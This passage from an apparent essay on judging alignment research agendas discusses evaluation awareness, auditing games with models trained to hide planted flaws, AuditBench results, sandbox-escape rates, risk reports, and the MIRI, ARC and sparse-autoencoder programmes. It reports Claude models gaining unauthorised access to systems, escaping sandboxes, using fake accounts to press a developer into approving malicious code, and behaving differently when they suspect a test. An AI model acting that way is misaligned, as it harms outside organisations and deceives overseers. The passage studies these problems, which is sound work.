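Counts of real incidents have a similar weakness, because they can rise when people search more thoroughly, even if the models haven't changed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and staff noticed the gap only while preparing material for an outside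 evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on one language model's internal activity. The classifiers distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of real use, and they classified existing safety tests as tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that the problem will become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have noticed a test.

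Expecting a test doesn't always improve behaviour, though. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude may have behaved worse because it had reason to think nothing was real.

### When safety scores follow capability

The obvious way to measure progress is to give successive models the same safety test. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found a problem with this. They combined the scores of dozens of models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then checked how closely each safety score followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. (Some scores went the other way. More capable models knew more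 that would help somebody build a weapon.)

Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of capability goes with 0.8 more points on a safety test. A new model is ten points more capable and scores nine points higher on the test. Capability alone would account for eight of those points, which leaves one to attribute to safety research. The other eight may still be good for users, but they are poor evidence that an alignment agenda is progressing, because they would probably have come anyway.

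That correction doesn't help with models that recognise tests. More capable models also tend to be better at recognising them, so a score can now rise because the model recognises the test, which is a worse reason than the one Ren's team identified. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that researchers had not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more powerful systems will resist human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks.

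### Scoring the auditor's tools

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested scoring the tools for examining models, not the models. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), he complained that in alignment "we don't know what we're doing or how to tell if it's working". Researchers who design learning algorithms can at least check whether average reward goes up, and he wanted a comparable number for alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour.

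His measure comes from what researchers call an auditing game:

1. Researchers train a hidden flaw into a model, such as a habit of flattering users. They also train the model not to admit it.
2. An automated auditor, which is another language model, questions the test model and tries to identify the flaw.
3. The researchers repeat the audit many times and record how often the auditor succeeds.
4. They give the auditor an extra tool and run the audits again. The tool's contribution is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it.

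People can also play the auditor, but only until they learn the answer. An automated auditor can start afresh each time, so one researcher can test a tool repeatedly during a project.

Marks gave the example of model diffing, which means finding how two versions of a model differ. Researchers usually test a diffing technique by applying it to some models and checking whether the results seem to match real differences. He proposed a harder test based on an existing experiment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also started to behave badly in unrelated conversations. An auditor would try to discover this bad behaviour, first with ordinary methods such as asking the model questions or searching its training data, and then with a diffing tool as well. If the auditor does just as well without the diffing tool, the technique hasn't helped with auditing.

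Marks had several reservations about his own measure. For open-ended audits, the field had only one good test model, which had taken an estimated 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. Researchers had used this model both to develop the auditor and to grade it. That is risky because the hard part of an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, and a researcher who already knows the answer can accidentally reveal it to the auditor.

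He also worried that researchers who validate their tools only on flaws they have planted may end up with tools that work on nothing else. He suggested using released models with publicly known faults, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering. But nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a released model, so such a test can't show how much the auditor missed. Planted flaws avoid that problem but are less realistic, so a useful measure probably needs both kinds of test.

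### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments on the post. He argued that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. The bigger an advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. For example, predicting which open questions in biology the theory of evolution would answer would have been about as hard as inventing the theory. He thought that if physicists just after Galileo had chosen a metric to improve, they would have lost most of the progress that followed.

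Ngo also thought that bad measures are worse than none because they mislead people. He wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than try to improve a score somebody else had designed.

Marks agreed about bad measures but said Ngo had not shown what was wrong with this one. He argued that people who claim an insight can show it is real by solving a problem nobody else can solve. His example was the atomic physicists of 1945, who produced a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He accepted that researchers may not know which problem to choose until they have had the insight, and was happy for them to choose one afterwards.

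The example also shows the limits of his test. Ernest Rutherford proposed the atomic nucleus in 1911, but a reviewer applying it in 1930 would have had no explosion to measure. Solving a new problem is good evidence for an insight, but a new idea that has not yet solved one may still be right.

Ngo proposed relying instead on the judgement of good researchers, who he thought can tell how good their own work is. The long-running programmes give some reason to doubt this. Lenat was confident in Cyc for decades, and Rosenbloom's determination did not show whether chunking would work. Ngo would presumably answer that he meant great researchers, but a funder can't easily identify those in advance.

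A more specific problem with audit success is that it measures only detection. A way to train models that never acquire hidden goals would be a huge advance in alignment, but it would not raise any auditor's score. Ngo's concern that a major advance changes what is worth measuring therefore applies here, although the score can still be useful to people who build auditing tools.

### Fifty-six flawed models

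Six months after the debate, Marks and colleagues had many more test models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), including Marks, planted 14 flaws, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each flaw in two ways, training models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 test models.

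The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another model decided whether any of them was right. Sheshadri's team audited every test model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. The table gives some of the results.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% | – |
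| Chat, plus the model's continuations of many pieces of raw text written by a helper model | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Chat, plus the model's attempts to write the user's next message, prompted by a helper model | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

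Most of the gain came from the helper. Without a helper to write varied prompts, the auditor reached about 35% with the same kinds of sampling. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the auditor. It used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess. Marks's measure showed this problem, which a demonstration of the tool alone would not have shown.

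However, the averages combine very different results. With Petri's transcripts, the auditor did worse overall but spotted a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. It helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. The headline figure would have been lower if the collection had included fewer document-trained models, even with the same tool.

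Two commenters on the original post had raised related concerns. Fabien Roger expected a tool's performance to vary enormously between test models. He thought researchers would learn more from finding models on which every existing method fails than from raising a success rate from 50% to 60%. Ryan Greenblatt worried that current models are bad at concealing information, so questioning them works better than it would on the systems that concern him most. This makes it hard to interpret the *AuditBench* finding that tools based on prompting beat those that examine a model's internals, since the main reason may be that the test models were too weak to hide information well.

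Marks expects the test models to change as AI changes, because old ones will stop being informative. But if researchers replace the test models, they can't compare this year's success rate with last year's unless they also run the old tools on the new models. ACT-R's researchers usually skipped this kind of work.

### Where feedback is weakest

An auditing game has a right answer, but some research is harder to check. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it. Researchers in some fields can see whether a number improved. In most of science, they must judge whether an experiment was good and what its result means, but further experiments can show that they were wrong. Mathematicians can check a proof. People doing what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, can only think and argue,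 and they never get to see the answer.

A lot of alignment research, such as *AuditBench*, is empirical and so resembles ordinary science. Other work is conceptual, including theories of what an agent is, accounts of how AI systems might become dangerous, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, and points out that researchers still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

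The signs from the earlier programmes are hardest to apply to conceptual work. A conceptual agenda may have no failed predictions because it makes none that anyone can check yet. Its reputation then depends mostly on peers' opinions, and Carnap's peers also thought his programme was going well. Proofs help a little, but a correct theorem doesn't show that its assumptions describe any AI system that people will build.

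Ideas that can't be tested yet may become testable later. Debate, for example, was mostly a theoretical proposal in 2018 and became testable as language models improved. A reviewer can therefore ask what would make an idea testable, and whether that is likely to happen before people need to rely on the idea.

Carlsmith expects people will need more conceptual advances to build a safe superintelligence. But he is cautiously optimistic that AI systems could match the best human alignment researchers without major ones. Those systems could then run many experiments on how to evaluate work that is harder to check, provided people can trust the results.

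### From 39% to 3.1%

A case from November 2026 shows that even a large and welcome change can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it was less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software safely. Anthropic had deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often each model used login credentials or files from outside it. The earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026).

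Mythos 5's behaviour in an AISI cybersecurity exercise with internet access was a real problem, not just an oddity of the test. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

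But almost any successor would look better beside Mythos 5, which Anthropic and AISI both found to be the most aggressive model they had tested. Mythos 5.2 was hardly better than Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, which had a rate of 3.3%.

Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic looked for suspicion inside the model as well as in what it wrote. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

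Suspicion of being tested could in principle account for the whole fall from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose that Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and that Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one and otherwise misbehaves in 39% of scenarios, as Mythos 5 did. If Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 39% × (1 − *s*), which equals 3.1% when *s* is about 92%. AISI's figure of 96% is above that, but it comes from a different test, and a model can notice that a situation might be a test without behaving differently as a result.

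The result for Opus 5.5 is some evidence against the idea that models behave well mainly because they suspect they are being tested. Awareness of tests affected its choices less often than it did Mythos 5.2's, so on that idea it should probably have done worse, yet its rate of misbehaviour was almost as low. Better training seems likely to have contributed, though nobody has shown by how much. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests.

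Researchers could get closer to an answer by running the same scenarios with the model's suspicion raised or lowered and comparing the results. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Until somebody measures that, the fall to 3.1% is reasonable evidence that developers can reduce a bad behaviour once they know about it and have a test for it, but much weaker evidence about behaviour nobody has thought to test. The rise in suspicion makes every other result from these tests less informative, though it doesn't show that the model is less aligned.

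### Low risk, but for what reason?

A developer can also combine all its evidence into one judgement about risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues for eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation the company lists is that its models may be more aware of tests than it believes.

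METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

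Overall risk can rise even when alignment improves. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model is misaligned, that it is capable enough to cause one, and that the safeguards fail. If the chances are 20%, 1% and 50%, each given the ones before, the overall risk is 0.1%. Alignment researchers then halve the chance of misalignment to 10%, but the next model is ten times as likely to be capable enough. The overall risk rises fivefold, to 10% × 10% × 50%, or 0.5%. Risk can also be low without any alignment work if the model is weak. An alignment agenda should therefore get credit only for changes in the chance of misalignment, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

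Risk ratings can also change because people learn something. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The models may have been no more dangerous than before, but Anthropic had found out that it knew less about them than it had thought. A funder who treated the higher rating as a setback for alignment research would be penalising the company for an honest correction.

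METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR says that nothing was redacted and that the conclusions didn't change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low for Mythos 5.2. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he called Anthropic's risk ratings in general "a function of vibes", because staff gather a lot of data and then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. For biological risks, he wanted to know what number would have changed the decision. If Anthropic published a similar number for misalignment before testing, outsiders could check whether a later change in the rating came from the models or from the people judging them.

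## How have alignment agendas fared against these signs?

Few alignment agendas have run long enough to have a track record, but researchers on three of them have stated their hopes, reported disappointing results and changed their plans. The three are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) mathematical research, the Alignment Research Center's attempt to explain neural networks in formal terms, and work on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into readable parts.

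### A theory of agents that nobody had built

MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, published its first research agenda in 2014. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who wrote it, wanted a mathematical theory of how a highly capable agent should reason, make decisions and learn what people value. They promised fairly little because nobody knew how to build such an agent. They argued that early theoretical work would make it easier to design aligned systems later.

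One of their problems was how to be uncertain about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. It therefore has no sensible probability for the claim that some digit of π is a 7 when nobody has calculated that digit. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published an answer called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market:

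1. Each mathematical claim has a contract that pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true. The contract's price is the reasoner's probability for the claim.
2. Suppose the reasoner charges 50 cents for "this digit is a 7" on each of 100 uncalculated digits.
3. A simple trading program sells one contract on each digit and collects $50. About ten of the digits turn out to be 7s, so it pays out $10 and keeps $40.
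4. The reasoner must set its prices so that no reasonably fast program can keep making money like this without limit while risking only a limited amount. Its prices for such digits therefore settle near 10 cents.

Garrabrant's team proved that an algorithm can do this, though theirs is far too slow to use. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had been lukewarm about MIRI's earlier papers and gave it $500,000 in 2016. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had very favourably reviewed the logical induction proof. But Daniel Dewey, who worked for the same funder, doubted that year that this kind of theory would help with AI systems as people were building them.

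MIRI also forecast its own progress. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant took over from Soares in predicting how far the group would get that year in each of five research areas. Few research groups make such forecasts, but MIRI chose the areas and judged the progress itself.

### Four years of work that outsiders couldn't see

In early 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to finding an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks, one that would produce systems people could understand and align from the start. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained this plan and announced that the group would share less of its research by default. Its leaders worried that a good result might help somebody else build dangerous AI sooner. They also thought researchers would explore ideas more freely if they didn't have to consider whether each one was safe to publish.

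The policy left donors with little to judge. In a 2018 review of AI safety research and charities, the pseudonymous donor Larks called MIRI the largest group working solely on existential risk from AI. Larks had donated to MIRI for years but declined that year because of the lack of disclosure. Open Philanthropy, however, recommended a $7.7 million grant in April 2020, the largest MIRI had received.

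Eight months later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the work its leaders had been most excited about. Soares wrote that the 2017 directions had "largely failed", because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main focus. The older work on agents continued and produced two new mathematical frameworks in 2020. Early in 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority, because its leaders now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its remaining theorists left later that year to continue their work elsewhere.

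In some ways the project ended unusually well. The people who had chosen it ended it themselves, in public, after less than four years, although they had enough money to continue. Most of the drug companies with one product and plenty of cash carried on. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI described itself as people with a shared concern who should drop any strategy that turned out to be wrong, a description that would hardly have fit Cycorp.

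An outsider can't tell whether MIRI stopped at the right time. The group published no milestones for the secret work and hardly any of its results, so the failure may already have been visible in 2018, or another two years might have changed the outcome. As with Cyc, secrecy also meant that someone looking for another way to build AI could learn from MIRI's announcement that the attempt had failed, but not where it had gone wrong.

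MIRI's leaders conclude from the record that the problem is very hard and time is short. If they are right, MIRI stopped for much the same reason as the two-step team whose deadline was too near. A critic such as Dewey could reply that the theory was always too far from real AI systems. The published evidence fits both explanations. Work on the older ideas has continued since MIRI lost interest in them, and Arb Research still listed agent foundations as an active agenda in 2025.

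### Explanations that someone can overturn

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, one to ten people work full time on its agenda. They want to explain a neural network's behaviour in a mathematical language that a computer can use, even if no person can read it. Such an explanation is weaker than a proof because it can rest on an assumption, such as that two events are unrelated, until somebody shows that the assumption is wrong.

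ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Someone who ran the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million runs in total. If they then learned that the second condition holds whenever the first does, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise to one in 10¹².

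ARC also requires its estimates to be what it calls mechanistic, meaning they never assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. For example, there might be a rough argument that a network with 1,024 possible inputs has an average output of 0. If someone then tried 100 inputs and got 1 every time, an ordinary statistician would put the average close to 1. ARC's estimate would be 100 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.1, until there was an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1. This caution could be useful because a deceptive model might behave perfectly on every input that anybody tests, though it looks perverse for a harmless network.

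### A forecast, and then a benchmark

ARC made an early forecast that outsiders can check. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from December 2022, divided the problem into three steps:

1. Define an explanation formally.
2. Find explanations for a model's important behaviours.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened for the reason the explanation gives.

It called all three very difficult but predicted significant progress on the first and third within six months. "Significant" is open to interpretation, but the third step has hardly advanced. In 2026 Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined conjecture and that it had mostly been set aside.

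ARC also admitted in 2025 that it previously had "no particular benchmark" for judging its methods. It then adopted one, which is to estimate the average output of any network at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. For example, if the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average of 10,000 random runs will typically be within about half a percentage point of the truth, so ARC's method has to be at least that accurate in the time those runs would take. The researchers noticed that an "explanation" could pass this test by simply containing the answer, so they required one explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

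This is a much better target than the earlier ones because random sampling is a simple rival that ARC didn't design and can't flatter. It has also led to results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) deals with networks whose connections have random strengths, as they do before training begins. The researchers worked out the average output from the connections alone, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best methods beat sampling across a huge range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. (They often took longer in practice, because nobody had tuned the code for the hardware.)

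The basic technique dates from ARC's work in 2022, but the researchers say they found the crucial details only because they were trying to beat sampling. By Lakatos's standard this is a good sign, because the new version grew out of the old plan and its prediction came true. But the success covers very little of what ARC needs. According to the page for a contest that ARC set up with the company AIcrowd to attract better methods, the current ones break down as networks get deeper. They also don't yet work on trained networks, which are the only kind used in practice.

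An earlier experiment on trained models had been less encouraging. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and ARC's Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a very rare output. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling. But extrapolating from the models' internal activity, the approach closer to ARC's hopes, did worse than searching for inputs likely to trigger the output.

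### Thirty-two parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is the best guide to the remaining gap. It is a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the values adjusted in training). Some of them take a list of numbers and identify which is the second largest.

| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
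| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into a few regions and used the parameters to show that the network is right in nearly all of them. Their calculation gave almost exactly the measured error rate, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match it. The number of regions grows exponentially with list length, so this approach fails on the largest of the three networks. In that network, they identified what five of the 16 hidden units do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 were too entangled to separate.

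ARC's researchers published the network and challenged outsiders to do better. One reader later said he had calculated its accuracy exactly, but he kept his code private. The researchers did their own analysis largely by hand and regard it as a warm-up for an automatic method, which may scale very differently. Large language models have billions of parameters or more, so the step from 32 to 432 parameters shows how early a stage the agenda has reached, but it doesn't prove that the agenda will fail.

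### An insider's doubts

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi explained why he had become very sceptical of the agenda after about 15 months as a researcher at ARC. His main worry was that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing in its parameters can explain why Obama became president. ARC would have to accept his presidency as a brute fact. But if it also accepted "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, its explanations would be no use for detecting deception.

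Matolcsi couldn't see where to draw the line, or how a program searching for explanations would avoid wasting effort. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, a program that rewards deeper explanations might start deriving the law of gravity, which the model hasn't learned.

He also reported that he had volunteered to write up ARC's plans but kept putting it off, because he could never present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu. A plan that a capable insider can't state after a year is hard to judge from outside, whether it is deep or confused. ARC supported him in publishing the criticism, which counts in its favour.

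One ARC researcher replied that a good formal account of explanation would be valuable whatever happened to the larger plan. He later conceded that no realistic use of such an account in alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts. In a longer reply in 2026, ARC said its plan had changed. It now thinks that everything about a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only facts about the outside world can be brute. It also no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. Instead, it thinks a network with a trillion parameters should have one explanation of about the same size that helps answer any typical question about the network.

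This makes the claim bolder and easier to refute, which is the kind of change Lakatos wanted to see. It doesn't yet answer Matolcsi's criticism, because the new version has not worked so far on a trained network of any size. Matolcsi wrote that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge the update.

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob raised a different objection in a comment on Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. He liked ARC's ideas about when to treat parts of a system as independent, but saw no strong evidence that they should be the foundation for a whole theory of neural networks. He compared using them this way to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from simple grid-based programs. Hilton called Vaintrob's comment probably the best critique of the agenda he had read. Hilton did not claim to rebut it fully, and agreed that ARC had at times focused on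 too specific a version of its idea.

### What ARC says would count as failure

Christiano left ARC for a time to work on AI policy and came back in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gave the agenda about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thinks explaining a network's behaviour may be about as easy as training the network to have it, but he puts the chance below 50%. He admitted that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks".

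He defended the bet as a backup. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and thinks most of them might fail together. ARC's work would then matter a great deal. Overall, he expects the work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

A reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like if nobody could read it. Christiano answered that it would never contain a statement that the program had stopped trying, but someone could use it to estimate the program's chance of winning, and the estimate would drop in games where the program wasn't trying. In the same way, one could estimate how likely an investigator would be to find something horribly wrong. He acknowledged that this would miss a takeover that no investigator would notice. Another reader objected that the parameters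 determine what a network computes, but not which of its computations serve human purposes. Winer seems partly to agree, since he thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

ARC has been unusually clear about what would count as failure. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months if its approach is wrong. He says ARC will give up any method that scales worse than training. Winer wrote that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

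ARC's failure so far is precise, because its methods work on networks before training but not after. Perceptron research had an equally precise failure in 1970 and later recovered, but many programmes that never recovered may have had one too. ARC missed its 2022 forecast, so its new one deserves some caution. The new forecast will at least be easy to check in 2027, by counting the trained networks that ARC can explain.

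### Splitting activity into features

Sparse autoencoders come from a different tradition, which tries to make networks understandable to people. A language model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Most of these numbers respond to an odd mixture of topics, though researchers had hoped each would stand for one thing. A popular explanation is that the model uses more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores each concept as a particular combination of numbers, called a direction, and the directions overlap.

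A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover those directions. It converts the activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features. In its basic form, training minimises

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards using few features. Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87).

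1. The model's activations are (2, 0).
2. The autoencoder can rebuild them as 2A. It can also use 3A + B + C, because B and C together cancel one of the As.
3. Both copies are perfect, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first case and 5 in the second. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.5, so training prefers 2A.
4. A strength of 1.95 does slightly better still, because the smaller penalty outweighs the small error. The autoencoder therefore tends to underestimate how strong its features are.

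This formula does not measure meaning. Researchers hoped that the features that made the copy most efficient would also be the concepts the model used, so that they could search those concepts for deception or other dangerous thoughts.

The early results were striking. In 2023 Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split 512 units of a small language model into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to interpret. The next year they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception. When they turned up the bridge feature, the model claimed to be the bridge. Google DeepMind then released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, so outsiders could use them without paying to train their own.

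Work on sparse autoencoders also showed warning signs. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with copies from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Several groups improved the formula to fix the underestimated feature strengths and other faults, and their autoencoders made more accurate copies with fewer features. This was technical progress, but accuracy and sparsity measured how well the autoencoder met its own training objective. Both could keep improving whether or not the features helped anyone make a model safer.

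### Losing to a simpler method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team directly tested whether sparse autoencoders are useful. In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported the outcome in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The task was to recognise harmful requests from a model's activations, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations.

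- The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests.
- A classifier that used the single best feature couldn't even fit its training examples.
- One that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but was distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

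A probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, apparently because the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. Other groups had similar results. That year, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared feature-based classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples or faulty labels, where features ought to help. They found no consistent advantage.

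DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It had found them fairly helpful for spotting flaws in datasets, but it suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. This is one of the clearest cases of researchers changing course because of evidence. The team had worked on the method a lot and published tools based on it, yet still ran a comparison with linear probes that could have shown the method to be worse. Linear probes are old and take little compute, however, so somebody could have run much the same test a year or two earlier.

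In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers start with a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure progress on a task that stands in for that problem. Arb Research now lists this approach as a separate agenda from the older aim of reverse engineering a network completely. Google DeepMind continued to develop its earlier tools, and released a new set for its Gemma 3 models the same month.

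### The case for carrying on

Researchers who kept using sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply that DeepMind chose a task that suits probes. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that the method is still powerful when nobody knows in advance which concepts matter. People looking for a hidden flaw in a model are often in that position. But this claim also needs to be tested against a baseline, and in *AuditBench*, tools for examining a model's internals did worse than prompting.

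Anthropic's researchers used a close relative of the method to trace how features influence one another. In 2025 they showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when completing a rhyming couplet, often picks the rhyme before it writes the line. They confirmed this by altering the planned word, which changed the line. They reported that their technique gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

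Hilton wrote that interpretability had done very little to beat baselines on practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that usefulness shouldn't be the main test, because by that standard Darwin would get no credit until somebody used his theory to breed better crops. He wanted to judge the field by whether its researchers understand networks better and make predictions that could turn out false, and he thought they clearly do. Another commenter agreed that sparse autoencoders often find directions that roughly match human concepts, but didn't think the evidence supported a much stronger claim.

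Vaintrob is right that a useful application can come long after a discovery. But people originally wanted features that would reveal deception, so it's fair to compare them with probes for that purpose. The rhyming experiment is good evidence that this line of work can teach researchers something new about networks, but weak evidence that a developer could rely on the method to catch a dangerous model. ARC's researchers share the older ambition of explaining a network completely and think the field has put too little work into fully understanding small ones.

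### A team that ended for other reasons

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and use it to do much of the work.

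The team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and many of those labels were wrong. On language tasks, with a method that encouraged GPT-4 to rely on its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The method worked much less well on other tasks, and the researchers said it was far from a solution.

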